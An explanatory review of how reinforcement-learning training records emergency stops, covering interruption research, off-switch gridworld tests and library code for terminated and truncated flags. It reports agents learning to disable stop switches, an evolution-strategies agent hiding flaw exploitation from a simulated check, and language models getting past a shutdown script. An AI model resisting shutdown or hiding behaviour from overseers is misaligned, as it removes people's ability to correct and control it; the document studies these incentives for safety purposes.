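In the bound, the loss from excluded states grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the learning loss grows roughly with the square root of that number. Stops therefore help most when training has to be short. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest training with stops at first and then continuing in the full task.

The researchers tested the idea on a slippery grid called FrozenLake, where the agent often slides sideways and only the goal brings a reward. They turned half the states into stops, choosing those the expert was least likely to visit. Two learning algorithms learned faster with little loss in performance. When the researchers turned too many states into stops, they removed some that the agent needed to reach the goal.

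When a program learns the allowed set from expert recordings, the theory requires far more recordings than the experiments did. For a task with 64 states, the bound requires about 1.5 million recorded episodes to keep the loss from estimation errors below 10% of the maximum return with 95% confidence. In experiments on FrozenLake, ten recordings could be enough.

In two tasks with continuous motion, the stops improved the final policy as well as the speed of learning. Without stops, an agent that had to balance a pendulum began by spinning it as fast as possible, and many Half Cheetah policies flipped the robot over and scooted along the ground. Simple upper and lower limits on the state variables, taken from a good policy's runs, ruled out both behaviors.

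These experiments compare training with stops to training without them, so they don't separate the effect of terminal marking from the benefit of resetting a hopeless attempt early. A set of allowed states also can't detect an agent that stays at its starting point for the whole episode, because the expert was there too. As one remedy, Ainsworth and colleagues propose ending the episode when the agent visits a state more often than the expert did, but they did not test this.

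### A policy that no longer needs the stops

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) use terminal marking to train a policy that will run without a supervisor, although the case for such marking seemed strongest when the supervisor would remain after training. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy that is safe when run from the task's starting point, such as one that brakes a robot to a halt. Whenever the learning policy proposes an action, a rule estimates the risk that the action will eventually lead to an unsafe state. If this risk exceeds the backup's risk by more than a set threshold, the backup takes over.

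The backup then steers the machine to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the proposed action leads to an absorbing state and earns a fixed penalty (−1 in the main theorem) instead of the task's reward. The backup's steps can help improve the risk estimate, but they don't enter the data that trains the policy.

Suppose a robot can take a detour to a state worth 80 or a forbidden shortcut to a state worth 90, and neither step earns a reward. The shortcut always triggers a stop with a penalty of 1. At γ = 0.99, the detour is worth 79.2. If the stop is recorded as a truncation, the shortcut is worth 88.1, so the robot takes it unless the designer raises the penalty above 9.9. If it is recorded as terminal, the shortcut is worth −1, so the robot takes the detour, and the designer doesn't need to know the value of either route to set the penalty.

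Wagener and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Replacing each stopped action with one that the rule allows improves any policy that triggers stops, because the new policy earns at least zero from that point on, while a stop earns a negative reward. Every optimal policy therefore never triggers a stop, however small the penalty.

The proof requires an allowed action in every state where a stop can occur. SAILR meets this condition by comparing each action's risk with the backup's. At least one action is always no riskier than the backup, and the rule doesn't stop such an action. If the backup has a 60% risk of failure in some state, an action with the same risk is still allowed. A rule that stopped every action with a risk above 30% would leave the agent with no allowed action in that state. The lander's rule on descent speed and height has this flaw, since it stops every action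 inside the forbidden region.

Without an allowed alternative, an agent may accept a stop to collect reward first. In an example from Wagener and colleagues, one action earns a reward of 1 but leads to a state where a stop is unavoidable. The only other choice earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the penalty must be at least 1.01 to make the agent refuse the reward. The required penalty grows with the delay before the stop, so no fixed penalty works for every delay. It is at least 2.7 if the stop comes 100 steps later, and about 152 if it comes 500 steps later.

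The proof also assumes a rule that always stops the same action in the same state, but a human supervisor is less consistent. In the task with a fast and a slow action, the fast action was still the better choice when the supervisor stopped only one fast step in 1,000, even with stops marked as terminal.

For policies that are close to optimal but not perfect, the size of the penalty matters. Let R be the penalty, and let ε be the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best return in the altered task. Let P be the chance that some better policy for the original task would trigger a stop, with later stops discounted. When the learned policy runs without the supervisor, two limits apply:

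- its return falls short of the better policy's by at most (|R| + 1/(1 − γ))P + ε
- its risk of failure exceeds the risk it would have with the supervisor by at most ε/|R|

With γ = 0.99, P = 1% and ε = 0.05, the limits are:

| Penalty | Largest loss of return, out of a possible 100 | Largest added risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.05 | 50 percentage points |
| −1 | 1.06 | 5 percentage points |
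| −2 | 1.07 | 2.5 percentage points |
| −10 | 1.15 | 0.5 percentage points |

The stated penalty barely affects the first limit because terminal marking already accounts for the most future reward an agent can lose, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 100. The second limit divides the training error by the size of the penalty, so a larger penalty gives a safer policy for the same error. This guarantee requires very accurate training. If the policy's return falls short by 1, which is 1% of the highest possible return, a penalty of −1 guarantees nothing, because the limit then allows a policy that is certain to fail.

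Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot that had to circle quickly within a narrow strip, and on a Half Cheetah that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. They set the penalty to −2 for the point robot and −0.1 for the cheetah. On the cheetah, SAILR broke the safety limit orders of magnitude less often during training than three methods based on constrained optimization. Its final return was similar to that of constrained policy optimization, one of the three.

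One version for the cheetah used a rule that looked only one step ahead. The robot never broke the safety limit in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the supervisor. The researchers think the rule probably left the robot in states with no allowed action. In further tests on the cheetah, larger penalties made the final policy safer but reduced its return, as expected from the two limits.

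These experiments don't fully match the theory, because both robots earn negative rewards when they move the wrong way. They also don't include a version of SAILR that truncates the stops, so the case here for marking them as terminal rests on the proof.

### A learner that predicts its own stops

SAILR's designer supplies the rule that decides when to intervene. A passenger who ends a ride offers no such rule, and may be reacting to several earlier mistakes. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore make the learner estimate what irritates the passenger. They define a termination Markov decision process, in which each action in each state has a hidden cost and the costs add up over the ride. At every step, the chance of a stop is

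ρ(C − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the total cost so far, and b sets the passenger's patience. The logistic function ρ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If b is 6 and each sharp turn adds 1 to C, the chance of a stop at each step is about 0.25% before any sharp turn, 0.7% after one and 27% after five. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

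Adding the accumulated cost C to the state makes this process Markovian, which it isn't in the original state. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an agent that knows the current state and C can do as well as one that remembers the whole ride. C plays the same role here as the clock does in a task with a real time limit.

The agent has to learn the costs from the stops. Each step on which the ride continues is also evidence, because it suggests that the total cost was still tolerable. The learner looks for the costs that make the recorded rides most likely, by maximizing

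Σ log(1 − ρ) over steps without a stop + Σ log ρ over stops − λ‖c‖².

The last term discourages extreme costs. A ride that ends after 300 steps provides 299 examples without a stop and one with. The error in each estimated cost shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Learning is slow when a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because one more mistake then hardly changes the probability.

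The practical version, Termination Policy Gradient (TermPG), trains three neural networks to predict the costs. For each action it uses the lowest of the three predictions, which keeps the agent from avoiding actions it has rarely tried. TermPG counts only costs from a recent window of steps, on the assumption that passengers forget earlier ones.

The critic uses the predicted chance of survival as its discount factor:

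Q(s,a,C) = r(s,a) + (1 − ρ) E[Q(s′,a′,C′)],

where C′ is the total after the next action's cost and ρ is the current chance of a stop. The factor 1 − ρ does the same work as 1 − φ in the formula for terminal marking, but now it depends on the history of the ride. Using the probability directly can also make the targets less noisy. If the future is worth 100 and the chance of a stop is 1%, a terminal flag gives 99 targets of about 100 for every target of 0. The survival factor can give a target of 99 each time.

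The formula implies, although the paper doesn't discuss it, that when costs accumulate, an agent that expects the ride to end soon has little reason for care. Suppose the car earns 1 per step, mistakes never fade, there is no time limit and b = 6. The expected length of the ride is about 404 steps before any sharp turn and 149 after one, so the first turn loses about 255 steps of reward. The fifth turn reduces the expected length from about 8.4 steps to 3.7, a loss of only about 4.7. A bonus of 5 per turn would therefore make the fifth turn worthwhile, but would be far too small to justify the first. The effect is weaker if the passenger forgets mistakes, because a period of good driving lengthens the expected ride and gives the agent more to lose.

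Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in a driving game where the car earned reward by overtaking on an endless five-lane road. In the first test, a simulated passenger disliked coins on the road, and the agent could learn this only from the stops. In the second, five human supervisors watched recorded driving and marked where they would end the ride because of "continual discomfort", which produced 512 examples of stops. The researchers fitted a model to these examples and used it as the passenger.

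| Method | Coin avoidance | Human-derived stops |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Policy gradient with memory of the ride | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Policy gradient with a fixed penalty per stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG without the survival discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| TermPG with a penalty for predicted costs | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The figures are average total rewards over five training runs, without penalties. The survival discount clearly helped in both tests. The version without the discount still had the accumulated cost as an input, so knowing the passenger's mood was not enough by itself. The method with memory could in principle have learned the best policy, but it did worse than TermPG in both tests.

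Some comparisons are less clear. With human-derived stops, TermPG scored 8.3 and the simple fixed penalty scored 7.4, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Adding a penalty for predicted costs hurt performance in the coin test. With human-derived stops, the paper's text reports that such penalties made little difference, but its table shows a rise from 8.3 to 11.8. A fitted model stood in for a human supervisor, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a person grows tired or changes their standards as the driving improves.

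On four simplified Atari games with artificial stop rules, TermPG's advantage over plain policy gradient ranged from slight in Asterix (1.0 against 0.8) to large in Breakout (8.2 against 1.4). TermPG took 67% longer to train on average. The tests show that predicting an ending can help a learner when a stop really does end the reward, but they did not compare marking a stop as terminal with marking it as truncated.

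### Violations that shorten the future

A stop doesn't have to remove all future reward or none of it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives each step a continuation factor α between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the agent breaks a limit more severely. The critic uses

Q(s,a) = αr(s,a) + γαE[Q(s′,a′)].

The factor reduces the current reward and all future rewards. In the experiments it was α = exp(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the strictness. With λ = 1, a total value of 100 for the current step and its future falls to about 90 for a violation of size 0.1, 37 for size 1 and 5 for size 3. A truncated stop with a penalty of 1 would leave 99, and a terminal stop would leave only the current step's reward minus the penalty.

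A violation doesn't reset the simulator, so the data includes what happens next, and the critic can learn the value of those states from experience. The replay buffer stores the raw rewards and violations, and the code recalculates α whenever it builds a target, so a change in strictness also applies to old data. A stored terminal flag, by contrast, still reflects the supervisor's judgment at the time of the stop. These advantages depend on a measurable violation and a machine that can safely continue, and if a person cuts the power, the record still ends at that point.

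This scheme applies the same factor to a given violation whether it is the first or the fifth, unlike the example of the passenger whose irritation accumulates. It doesn't suit safety limits that work like a budget, such as a total amount of fuel, where the sum of all violations matters. The paper proves that keeping the survival probability fixed doesn't in general limit that sum.

A violation can also affect other terms in the objective, such as the penalty many algorithms apply when the policy moves away from a reference policy. Under what the paper calls absorbing-state semantics, a violation reduces both later rewards and later penalties, while virtual termination reduces only the rewards. Virtual termination would have had nothing to remove in the lander runs with zero reward, but the paper doesn't test it on emergency stops.

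The main experiment trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk within limits on speed, joint torque, ground forces and muscle use. The version with virtual termination matched the most realistic gait of an earlier specialized method. It reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the earlier method, and its training was much more stable. It did well on only some of a set of standard safety tasks, depending on whether the limit worked like a budget.

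The walker's reward was 1 − f, where f measures effort. The paper shows that adding a constant to the reward is the same as rewarding the agent by that amount for survival, so the 1 gives the agent a reason to avoid violations.

### When avoiding stops serves the task

Tennenholtz and colleagues write that avoiding termination and maximizing reward "are, in fact, aligned". A longer episode gives the agent more time to earn reward. Pronovost and colleagues, however, found that their lander learned to avoid terminal stops and lost its ability to land. The two findings are compatible because the first depends on rewards that are never negative and already describe the task.

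The rewards in the termination decision process lie between 0 and 1, so a stop can never spare the agent a negative reward. It can in tasks where designers penalize the agent for using time or energy.

Non-negative rewards encourage an agent to avoid stops, but they don't ensure that it does its job. A lander rewarded only for staying in the air would hover. In the driving game, overtaking is both the task and the only source of reward, so a car gains from avoiding a stop only if it uses the extra time to overtake.

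The lander in the zero-reward runs had no such reward to pull its policy back to the task as it learned to avoid stops.

Even when the reward describes the task, the alignment holds only where stops actually end the reward. If the supervisor leaves after training, the agent's caution lowers its reward without preventing any stops. SAILR is designed to accept this kind of loss in exchange for a policy that stays within the rules without a supervisor.

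A task that ends in success needs more care than one that continues indefinitely, such as driving on an endless road. FrozenLake gives a reward only at the goal, so extra steps are useful only as further chances to get there. Extra steps would have value in themselves for a lander that received 1 for every step in the air and 100 for landing. At γ = 0.99, hovering forever is worth 100, the same as landing safely at any time. If stops are terminal, even a small risk of a stop on the way down makes hovering the better choice. With a landing bonus of 200, landing immediately remains better until that risk reaches about one half.

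## Does truncation make an agent indifferent to being stopped?

A policy can reduce the number of stops by behaving so carefully that the supervisor has no reason to step in, or by preventing the intervention itself, for example by disabling the button or hiding the behaviour that would trigger it. Designers want the careful behaviour, but no term in the critic's target depends on why the stop probability fell. Slowing down and disabling the button both raise the value of the next state because they make later stops less likely.

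In the earlier task, a slow action earns 1 a step, and a fast one earns 1.2 but triggers a stop 1% of the time. Suppose the agent can also spend one step, without reward, on disabling the stop permanently. Going fast forever is then worth 120, so disabling the stop is worth 0.99 × 120, or 118.8, after discounting for the one-step delay.

| Marking and penalty per stop | Slow | Fast, switch intact | Disable the switch, then fast |
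|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, no penalty | 100 | 60.3 | 118.8 |
| Terminal, penalty 1 | 100 | 59.8 | 118.8 |
| Truncated, no penalty | 100 | 120 | 118.8 |
| Truncated, penalty 1 | 100 | 119 | 118.8 |
| Truncated, penalty 2 | 100 | 118 | 118.8 |
| Truncated, penalty 30 | 100 | 90 | 118.8 |

If a safety stop is recorded as terminal, the agent gains from disabling the switch even when the stated penalty is zero, because the unstated penalty remains. If the stop is recorded as a truncation with no penalty, disabling the switch only wastes a step. With truncation, the agent gains from disabling the switch only when the penalty exceeds 1.2.

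A designer who wants the agent to slow down needs a penalty above 20. With a penalty that large, the agent learns to be cautious if it can't reach the switch, but it learns to disable the switch if it can reach it and disabling it takes no more than 18 steps.

Pronovost and colleagues could not have observed this problem in their lander experiments, because none of the lander's actions could disable the program that issued the stops.

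### Learning as if interruptions had ended

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, look for learners that neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, which gives the robot more reason to stay inside, although nobody meant to change the task.

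Their solution leaves the environment as it is and temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- an initiation function I(s), between 0 and 1, that determines whether state s calls for an interruption
- a number θ, also between 0 and 1, that limits how often an interruption takes effect
- an interruption policy π_INT, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff

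The agent's ordinary policy π is the base policy. With the scheme in place, the agent takes action a in state s with probability

θI(s)π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a|s).

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence of θ values, rising toward 1, under which the base policy becomes optimal in the long run. Optimality is judged from the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches, assuming no further interruptions. The strong version of the definition requires the gap between the base policy's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time.

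An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives is not always indifferent to being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example in which γ = 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, a also earns 1, but an interruption forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2 and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the value of a falls below 1.75. The agent then prefers b, so it never enters the second state and is never interrupted again.

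### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that differ only in how they value the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available there, so its target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′). Sarsa uses r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, which during an interruption is the forced action.

Suppose the step to s′ gives no reward, γ is 0.99, the best action in s′ is worth 50, and standing still there is worth 10. Q-learning's target is 49.5 whether or not a person interrupts. Sarsa's target is 49.5 without an interruption and 9.9 with one. If a person interrupts on 20% of visits, Sarsa's estimate settles near 41.6, which gives the agent a reason to avoid s′.

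Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by drawing a′, the next action used in its update, from the base policy even when the agent takes a different action. The new version, Safe Sarsa, converges to the same values as it would without interruptions.

Both proofs require a finite task in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often while its random exploration fades. An interruption that always took effect could prevent this, so the scheme includes θ.

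One schedule that works sets the exploration rate to c/√n and θ to 1 − c′/√n, where n counts visits to the state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. In a state that always calls for an interruption, an action that neither the greedy policy nor the interruption policy would choose has probability cc′/(mn), where m is the number of actions. The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent keeps trying the action. But the sum grows very slowly, and with two actions and both constants set to 1, the agent tries the action about seven times in the first million visits.

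In a physical machine, this condition would mean ignoring some presses of the button. A second schedule sets θ to 1 − c′/log t at step t. With c′ = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruption signals after a million steps. A smaller constant lowers that share but slows exploration further. The draws are independent at each step, so holding the button down would soon work, but even a short delay may be too long when a person is near the machine.

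The result extends beyond small tables of states. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak version for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether the property holds for methods that search directly for a good policy, and how to treat interruptions the agent knows about in advance.

### How this compares with truncation

Without a penalty, the truncated target is essentially the same as Safe Sarsa's, provided the critic's value for s′ is based on the actions the current policy would choose there. Both methods estimate the value as if the interruption had not happened.

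Orseau and Armstrong's agent keeps acting during the interruption, so the next record starts from s′, and the agent can return there later. An emergency stop instead ends the episode, so if every visit ends in a stop, no data directly corrects V(s′). The exploration condition then fails, and the convergence proofs no longer apply, even though the formula for the target is the same.

The two methods also differ in how they treat penalties. The proofs assume that an interruption changes the agent's actions but not its rewards, whereas RIFT penalizes stops in order to change the policy. An agent that learns from that penalty can't also converge to the policy it would have learned without stops, unless the two policies happen to be the same.

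Richard Möhn ran an informal experiment in CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. An interruption ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right. Möhn ran each algorithm for at least 156 training rounds of 200 episodes and recorded the cart's average position. To make the comparison fair, he excluded everything that happened in the uninterrupted runs after the cart passed the 1.0 mark.

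| Algorithm | Mean position, uninterrupted | Mean position, interrupted | Shift to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa with longer-range updates | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.060 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.087 |

Q-learning moved away from the line at least as much as Sarsa did. This seems to contradict the theory, but the proofs used a different interruption scheme. Here, the interruption took effect at every crossing, forced no alternative action and left no further steps to learn from. The shifts were also small compared with the spread of positions (standard deviations between 0.37 and 0.49). Möhn had drawn firm conclusions from an earlier notebook but withdrew them because the numbers varied widely between runs and the method had flaws. He presented the second notebook mainly as a list of questions.

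### A switch worth disabling without a terminal flag

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a small test in which an agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for every step. Its direct route goes over a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode reaches its 100-step limit, while it keeps losing 1 point per step. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button.

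Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 4. Without the button, the agent scores 40 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30. With the button, it always scores 36. Disabling the switch therefore gains the agent 66 points on average, even though the interruption doesn't end the episode and no stop is marked as terminal. The incentive comes from the missed goal and the points lost while waiting.

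Truncation at the 100-step limit wouldn't remove this incentive. If the agent knows it will stay stuck, has 90 steps left and uses a discount factor of 0.99, being held is worth about −60 if the limit is treated as terminal. If the code bootstraps at the limit instead, the value is −100, because the estimate includes waiting that never happens.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents that were recent at the time. A2C, which learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning that uses a neural network, did not. Each result comes from 20 training runs of a million steps, with the worst quarter of runs removed.

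Rainbow's result depended on which action the code stored while the interruption held the agent in place. The researchers had to change their software so that it stored the action the environment carried out, a push against the wall, instead of the move to the left that the agent had proposed.

A simple calculation shows why the recorded action mattered. Suppose the next tile is worth 40, and each interrupted episode adds 90 steps of waiting for every free step from another episode. If the executed action is recorded, moving left from the interruption tile is worth −1 + 0.99 × 40, or 38.6. If the proposed action is recorded, 90 of every 91 attempts to move left appear to fail, and a critic that weights all records equally estimates the move's value at about −27. The agent would then have good reason to disable the switch, although its algorithm and rewards were unchanged.

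Longer returns can undo the protection in the same way, because a return that adds up several real rewards includes the rewards of forced actions. Leike and colleagues restricted Rainbow to one-step targets because three-step returns made it respond to altered actions in another of their tests. This problem arises with takeovers but not with emergency stops that end the episode, since those stops leave no forced actions to add.

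### What decides whether an agent responds

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compared two versions of Sarsa, both on-policy, meaning that they learn about the policy they follow. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the environment carries out, while Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Only Empirical Sarsa learned to disable the switch. This showed that Leike and colleagues were wrong to explain their results by the difference between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones, such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another.

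They also tested evolution strategies, a form of direct policy search that varies the whole policy and keeps the variants that earn the most total reward. Orseau and Armstrong had left direct policy search as an open question. Agents trained this way also disabled the switch.

Two further tests showed other effects of ignoring interventions. In one, which Leike and colleagues designed, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. In the other, the agent can perform a task in simulation or in reality, and can exploit a flaw in the reward in either place. Doing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives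 a reward of −3.

| Algorithm | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the simulated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Exploits the flaw openly and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Exploits the flaw openly and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, where nobody checks |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves honestly in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality |

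In the simulated check, each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies learned to hide the behaviour that would have triggered an intervention, and earned the most reward by doing so. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa never learned from the interventions. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may still be preferable, because their open exploitation reveals the faulty reward to the supervisor.

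The whisky test shows a drawback of indifference, because the algorithms that ignored the switch also ignored the damage they did to themselves. Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm could pass both tests if the designer chose which interventions to record as changes to the agent's actions and which as part of the environment. A designer makes the same choice when marking a stop as terminal or truncated.

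They also distinguish two incentives. An adversarial state incentive leads an agent to steer toward situations with less interference, for instance by disabling the switch in advance. An adversarial policy incentive leads it to change its present action, or the policy itself, so that the intervention doesn't trigger. This division doesn't separate tampering from good behaviour, because a lander that brakes to avoid triggering a stop and a policy that has learned to look harmless are both responding to the intervention.

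Interrupting one agent can also affect others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes, but is afraid to when the second car is close behind, so the second car learns to follow too closely.

El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the requirement of an optimal policy with the requirements that agents keep exploring and that their updates not depend on the interruptions. A rule like Q-learning's meets both requirements if every agent observes all the others' actions. If each agent observes only its own actions, it learns from the others' forced behaviour, which El Mhamdi and colleagues correct by removing interrupted steps from the data. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories can introduce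 bias, so this remedy is specific to the setting in which El Mhamdi and colleagues proved it.

### Training and measuring indifference directly

Recent work makes indifference an explicit training goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes gridworld experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to prolong the episode. The researchers score the agent's neutrality as

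−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the chance that the episode has length l. The score is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length. A separate score, usefulness, compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Such an agent has no preference for a longer episode, but it still presses the button some of the time. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 0 for an agent that always or never presses the button, and reaches its maximum of 1 for an agent that presses it half the time. Thorstad objects that this neutrality can lose a lot of reward. If the long episode offers 100 coins and the short one offers 1, the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect 100.

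Other researchers measure how language-model agents respond to shutdown. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got past the script and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad cautions that this was a single harmless task, and cites a follow-up in which clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

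In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming and command-line work, and gave seven newer models a way to verify who had sent them. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks. Some models verified the request and carried on anyway, often to finish the job.

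An agent that usually complies with stop requests may be stopping too readily rather than being indifferent to being stopped. In a separate test without verification, Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in the files the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely refused a genuine request, stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did. Neither study varied how training recorded a stop, so we can't tell whether truncation would have changed the results.

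### What truncation leaves unprotected

Truncation removes one motive for resisting a stop, because the target no longer includes a loss of future reward. An explicit penalty still teaches the agent to avoid stops by whatever means sacrifices the least reward. Without a penalty, the agent has nothing to gain from disabling the switch, but it has no reason to preserve it either. If the button in the warehouse lay on the shortest route to the goal, an agent perfectly indifferent to interruptions would step on it.

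Neither marking therefore guarantees that a policy will leave the stop mechanism alone. MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, describes safe interruptibility as part of corrigibility, a broader property whereby an agent helps its operators maintain, improve or replace it. For the off-switch task, Leike and colleagues suggest teaching the agent that disabling any interruption mechanism brings a negative reward. This would let the critic distinguish tampering from careful behaviour under either marking, provided the training system can recognize tampering.

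## How is the choice carried out in training software?

Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, marked the end of an episode with a single flag, `done`. The flag meant only that the environment needed a reset, so it was true after a crash and also after a time limit. The entry `TimeLimit.truncated` in a dictionary of extra information distinguished the two cases. The Farama Foundation found that many programs ignored this entry, which the documentation did not explain. On 21 July 2022, the foundation's developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (a DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural-network version of Q-learning). Only the tutorial from TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, handled both endings correctly.

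Since version 0.26 of Gym, each step returns two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, instead of the single flag `done`. The developers considered keeping `done` and storing the reason for the ending inside it, but old programs would then have kept running with their errors intact. Now a program written for four return values receives five and fails at the first step.

They also rejected TensorFlow Agents' solution, in which the environment returns a discount factor instead of `done`, because it had the same drawback and they wanted Gymnasium to describe environments without assuming a particular learning method. A discount factor can express more than two flags can, though. It can be 0 after a crash, γ after a truncated stop, and an intermediate value for a robot that resumes work after a delay. In Gymnasium, a designer who wants that intermediate value has to record the delay separately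 and change the critic's code.

### A wrapper for emergency stops

The truncated flag isn't reserved for time limits. The Farama Foundation defines truncation as an ending caused by any condition outside the Markov decision process, so a designer who regards the supervisor as external can use the flag for stops. The usual place to set it is a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the training program:

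```
function step(action):
    next_obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    if stop_requested():
        reward = reward - penalty
        truncated = True
        info["safety_stop"] = True
    return next_obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

The wrapper never changes `terminated`. If the lander crashes on the same step as the stop, both flags are true, and the crash still counts as a real end. The `safety_stop` entry lets users count safety stops separately from time limits, which also set `truncated`.

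The matching critic update is short:

```
target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * V(next_obs)
```

Here `next_obs` has to be the observation from the stopped step, before any reset. Algorithms that add up errors over several steps, such as PPO with generalized advantage estimation, also need to know where the episode ends:

```
over = terminated or truncated
delta = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * V(next_obs) - V(obs)
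advantage = delta + gamma * lam * (1 - over) * next_advantage
```

The program runs these lines on each step of the data, from last to first. The target uses only `terminated`, while the running sum uses `over` and so stops after either kind of ending. To mark safety stops as terminal instead, the designer would set `terminated` in the wrapper and leave the rest unchanged.

### When code merges the flags

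In the earlier example, a stop has a penalty of 1, no task reward and a next state worth 50. If the code combines the termination and truncation flags before it computes the target, the target is −1 instead of 48.5, and the stop is treated as terminal even though the designer didn't choose that.

CleanRL, a library of single-file algorithms, combined the flags this way in its PPO code. In *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*, Josh00-Lu proposed using the termination flag for the one-step error and either flag to end the running sum, as in the lines above.

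According to Josh00-Lu (2024), the change mattered most in tasks such as Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, where truncations are more common than terminations. Another user reported that CleanRL had consistently done much worse than Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, on one task, but matched it once it bootstrapped from the final observation. These reports are informal, and Josh00-Lu acknowledged that more extensive experiments might be needed.

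In Stable-Baselines3, the PPO code adds γV(s′) to the truncated step's reward and then treats the episode as over. This gives the same target as the pseudocode, and the sum still stops at the boundary. A safety stop that reaches the library with only the truncated flag set therefore gets the truncated target.

The merging error can go unnoticed while a project has no truncated episodes. sash-a (2024), a developer of Mava, a library for training several agents together, explained that the error in Mava's PPO systems caused no trouble because none of the environments then in use truncated episodes. Adding an emergency-stop wrapper to such a project would introduce truncations, and the error would then affect training.

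Version 0.4 of TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, uses `terminated` to remove the next state's value and `done` to stop the running sum. If the caller doesn't supply `terminated`, the code uses `done` for both, so it treats every truncated stop as terminal without showing an error message. The library also has a helper, `terminated_or_truncated`, that combines the flags to decide when to reset, but its output is wrong for the critic's target.

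A programmer can overcorrect by replacing `done` with `terminated` everywhere. The target is then right, but the running sum no longer resets between the stopped episode and the next one. If the first action of the next episode has an advantage of 10, then at λ = 0.95 it adds about 9.4 to the advantage of the stopped action and about 5.1 to that of an action ten steps earlier. Neither action influenced the later episode. For policies with memory, the code should also clear the memory after either kind of ending.

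### When a reset replaces the final observation

Programs often run many copies of an environment at once and reset each copy automatically when its episode ends. With some reset methods, the observation returned with the step that ends an episode is already the first of the next episode. The state the agent had reached is in the extra information returned with that step, and a program that doesn't fetch it from there bootstraps from the wrong state.

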